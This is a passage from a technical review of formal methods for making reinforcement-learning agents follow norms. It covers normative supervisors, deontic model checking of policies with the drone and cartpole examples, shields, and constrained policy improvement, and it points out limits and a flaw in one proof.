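Images and text also have to be converted into labels before the prover can reason about them. Neufeld gives the example that accessing a certain file counts as violating patient privacy. The prover can apply this norm easily if the norm base names the file. But if a norm forbids disclosing patient data and an agent is about to send an email, another learned model would probably have to decide whether the text discloses such data. If that model is wrong, the supervisor can reach the wrong verdict through valid reasoning, and a reader would have to question the model's label to find the error.

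The supervisor judges only the present act, so when an act does harm only later, the designer has to express that harm as a feature of the act. On a farm, for instance, a constitutive norm could state that leaving a gate open counts as endangering the animals. This works for consequences the designer has foreseen.

Alcaraz, who tested π-NoCCHIO on taxi gridworlds, says that people often have to write explicit norms by hand. Finding the reasons that suspend a norm, and the further reasons that reinstate it, may be harder still. According to Alcaraz, this could drastically limit where the approach is usable. Alcaraz's thesis therefore includes an algorithm that extracts such reasons from data, and compares its accuracy with that of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on several datasets.

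Neufeld and colleagues hope to infer norms from logs of how agents behave. Logs record what agents did, which may differ from what they should have done. Neufeld similarly objects to training agents on human demonstrations because nobody has proposed a way to verify that the demonstrations are ethical.

### Checking a whole policy

Another approach is to check a finished policy before anyone uses it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) does this with Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic. In the running example, a drone carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the best policy takes the shortest route, which passes over a playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The requirement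 has to be probabilistic because the wind blows the drone off its chosen course 30 per cent of the time.

This logic derives duties from rewards, whereas the duties in a norm base come from rules that somebody wrote. At a given moment, an agent ought to ensure an outcome if every action with the highest expected value guarantees it. Suppose an agent can take either of two roads. The first leads to a fork, where one branch guarantees A and is worth 7, and the other is worth 6.8. The second road guarantees B and has the highest value, 7.5, so the agent ought to ensure B.

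If the branch that guarantees A were worth 10 instead, the first road would be best, but taking it would not guarantee A, because the agent could still choose the wrong branch at the fork. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore define a *strategic obligation*, which assumes the agent will keep acting optimally. An agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A if every optimal policy guarantees A, as is the case in this version of the example.

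The model checker works as follows:

1. It computes an optimal policy from the rewards and the transition probabilities.
2. It deletes every action that this policy does not take, which leaves a process with only random transitions.
3. It passes this process to Storm, a program that checks probabilistic requirements, and asks whether the requirement holds.

If several policies are optimal, the checker checks only one, although the definition refers to all of them. It could therefore report an obligation that another optimal policy would break. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas made this choice for simplicity and say the algorithm could check every optimal policy.

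The checker effectively tests the reward function. For the drone, it would find no obligation to avoid the playground, because the best policy flies over it. This result shows the designers that their rewards conflict with their requirement. Read literally, it means that the drone has no duty to avoid the playground, but it does not make flying over the playground acceptable. A supervisor's norms, by contrast, hold regardless of the reward for breaking them.

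### A larger model, with simpler requirements

The largest test used the cartpole problem, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. Because the cart's position and the pole's angle are continuous, the researchers used a finite approximation that a program had built from recorded movements. It had 50,000 states with 15 actions each, and more than 3 million transitions.

The tests covered 20 formulas, such as whether the pole's angle has at least a 0.1 probability of always staying in the middle fifth of its range. For the seven formulas with reported times, checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an older laptop processor, while checking whether *some* policy could meet the requirement took 47 to 63 seconds. Obligations were probably faster to check because the checker only has to examine one policy, which reduces the process to fewer than 200,000 transitions.

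A 25-second check takes as long as about 23,000 average SPINdle queries, but the designers need to run it only once per requirement, and it covers everything the policy may do in the future. The formulas were used to test speed, though. They concern regions of the track and ranges of angles, and none of the listed formulas has an exception or conflicts with another.

The result also concerns the approximate model of the cart. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that models of this type accurately abstract neural policies, but here a random policy produced the recorded movements, and the checker then worked out the best policy for the model. The timings do not show whether a neural network trained on the real cart would meet the same requirements.

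### Changing a policy to meet an obligation

If the best policy fails the check, a second algorithm modifies it. The policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the chance of meeting the requirement and the expected reward, then adjusts the policy step by step.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of combining the two goals on the drone's small grid, which has 16 states where the drone still has a decision to make. The unmodified policy had an expected reward of 142.

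- The first blends the policy that earns the most with the policy that is most likely to avoid the playground. No blend that met the requirement earned more than the cautious policy itself.
- The second follows the average of the two directions of improvement. The probability of avoiding the playground rose to almost 1, but the reward fell to just below 110.
- The third improves compliance while the probability is below 0.75 and improves the reward once it is above. The reward settled at almost 120, nearly 10 per cent better than with the other two.

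Under the third method, the probability oscillates around the threshold of 0.75, so a designer who needs a guarantee has to stop at a step where it is above 0.75. This threshold allows the drone to cross the playground on up to a quarter of its flights. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that in practice the threshold should come from an analysis of the risk that stakeholders are willing to accept.

The grid needed 64 partial derivatives, one for each action in each state, while the cartpole model would need 750,000. A small search over settings suggested that a few of the largest derivatives may be enough for a good result. The researchers find this encouraging for larger problems, but they did not modify a policy for the cartpole.

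They also tested a shield that blocked any action that would violate a requirement. In 24 random grids of 12 by 12 cells, an agent had to discover the rewards as it explored, and had to avoid coins with a probability above 0.75 even though each coin was worth 5 points. When the agent learned only from rewards behind the shield, it never took a forbidden action, but the probability that its policy would comply without the shield fell below 0.2 on average. The shield prevented violations without teaching the policy to avoid them. A normative supervisor that filters a policy during training would have the same limitation, so a record without violations is not enough reason to remove it.

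Compliance without the shield improved when the agent also adjusted its policy towards the requirement. According to the graph's caption, though, the average probability levelled out below the threshold.

Exceptions are harder to express in this framework than in defeasible deontic logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider letting the drone cross the playground if it has visited a checkpoint where someone inspects its cargo. Under their formula, if the probability of crossing the playground is at least 0.75, the probability of visiting the checkpoint must be at least 0.9. The formula compares probabilities over all flights and does not link the two events within a single flight. A drone that crossed the playground on every flight but skipped the checkpoint on one in ten would satisfy it, despite sometimes carrying uninspected cargo over the children. A drone that crossed on 70 per cent of its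 flights and never visited the checkpoint would also satisfy it.

In their test, avoiding the playground was worth just under 120 and visiting the checkpoint less than 40, so the algorithm chose avoidance. They explain that the checkpoint route scored badly because a policy depends only on the current cell. The drone cannot remember that it has passed the inspection, so it does not switch to the shorter route. The supervisor's persistent facts and the automata of restraining bolts provide this memory, but each remembered fact makes the model larger.

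The logic can express contrary-to-duty obligations. In one example, an agent ought to ensure that a medicine cabinet is full, and if it is not, the agent ought to ensure that the next step is an order.

### Improving a policy without breaking the requirement

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address an oddity in this approach. After the algorithm has modified the drone's policy, the drone avoids the playground, but its rewards have not changed, so by the logic's definition it still has no obligation to do so. They suggest thinking of two reward functions. One describes the agent's mission, and the other, which nobody writes down, is the one whose best policies meet the obligation. The agent should then maximise the mission reward among the policies that maximise the unwritten one.

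They acknowledge that, for some temporal requirements, no reward given step by step makes the best policy meet the requirement, and they suspect the same is true of the requirements in their logic. If so, the hidden reward would have to assign a value to each complete course of events. Deciding which courses deserve a high value takes a logical statement of the requirement, so the reward would no longer explain where the obligation comes from.

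Their algorithm starts with the policy that is most likely to meet the requirement, then goes through the states one by one. In each state, it rules out actions that make the requirement too unlikely and switches to an action with a higher reward if one remains. They prove that the process ends at a local optimum, a policy that no permitted change in a single state can improve. A better policy that differs in several states may still exist.

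The proof also includes the claim that every intermediate policy meets the requirement, but this is false for the algorithm as printed. The algorithm compares the threshold with the probability of success *from the current state*, but the requirement concerns the probability from the start. Suppose a robot must reach its charger with probability at least 0.5. It gets from the start to a corridor half the time and otherwise breaks down. If it always reaches the charger from the corridor, it just meets the requirement. A more rewarding action in the corridor that leads to the charger half the time would pass the algorithm's test, but it would lower the probability from the start to 0.25. A designer can catch such errors by running the model checker on the final policy.

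Makarova and Abbas tested their algorithm on two models, with four and six states, which are small enough that they could list every policy and find the best one for comparison. The algorithm found the best policy on the smaller model but stopped at a local optimum on the larger one, so they let it choose random actions some of the time. For a requirement to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, the most successful setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. Every run of the algorithm they timed took less than 0.2 seconds. Their method does not yet deal with conflicts between norms and, like the model checker, needs the probability of every transition.
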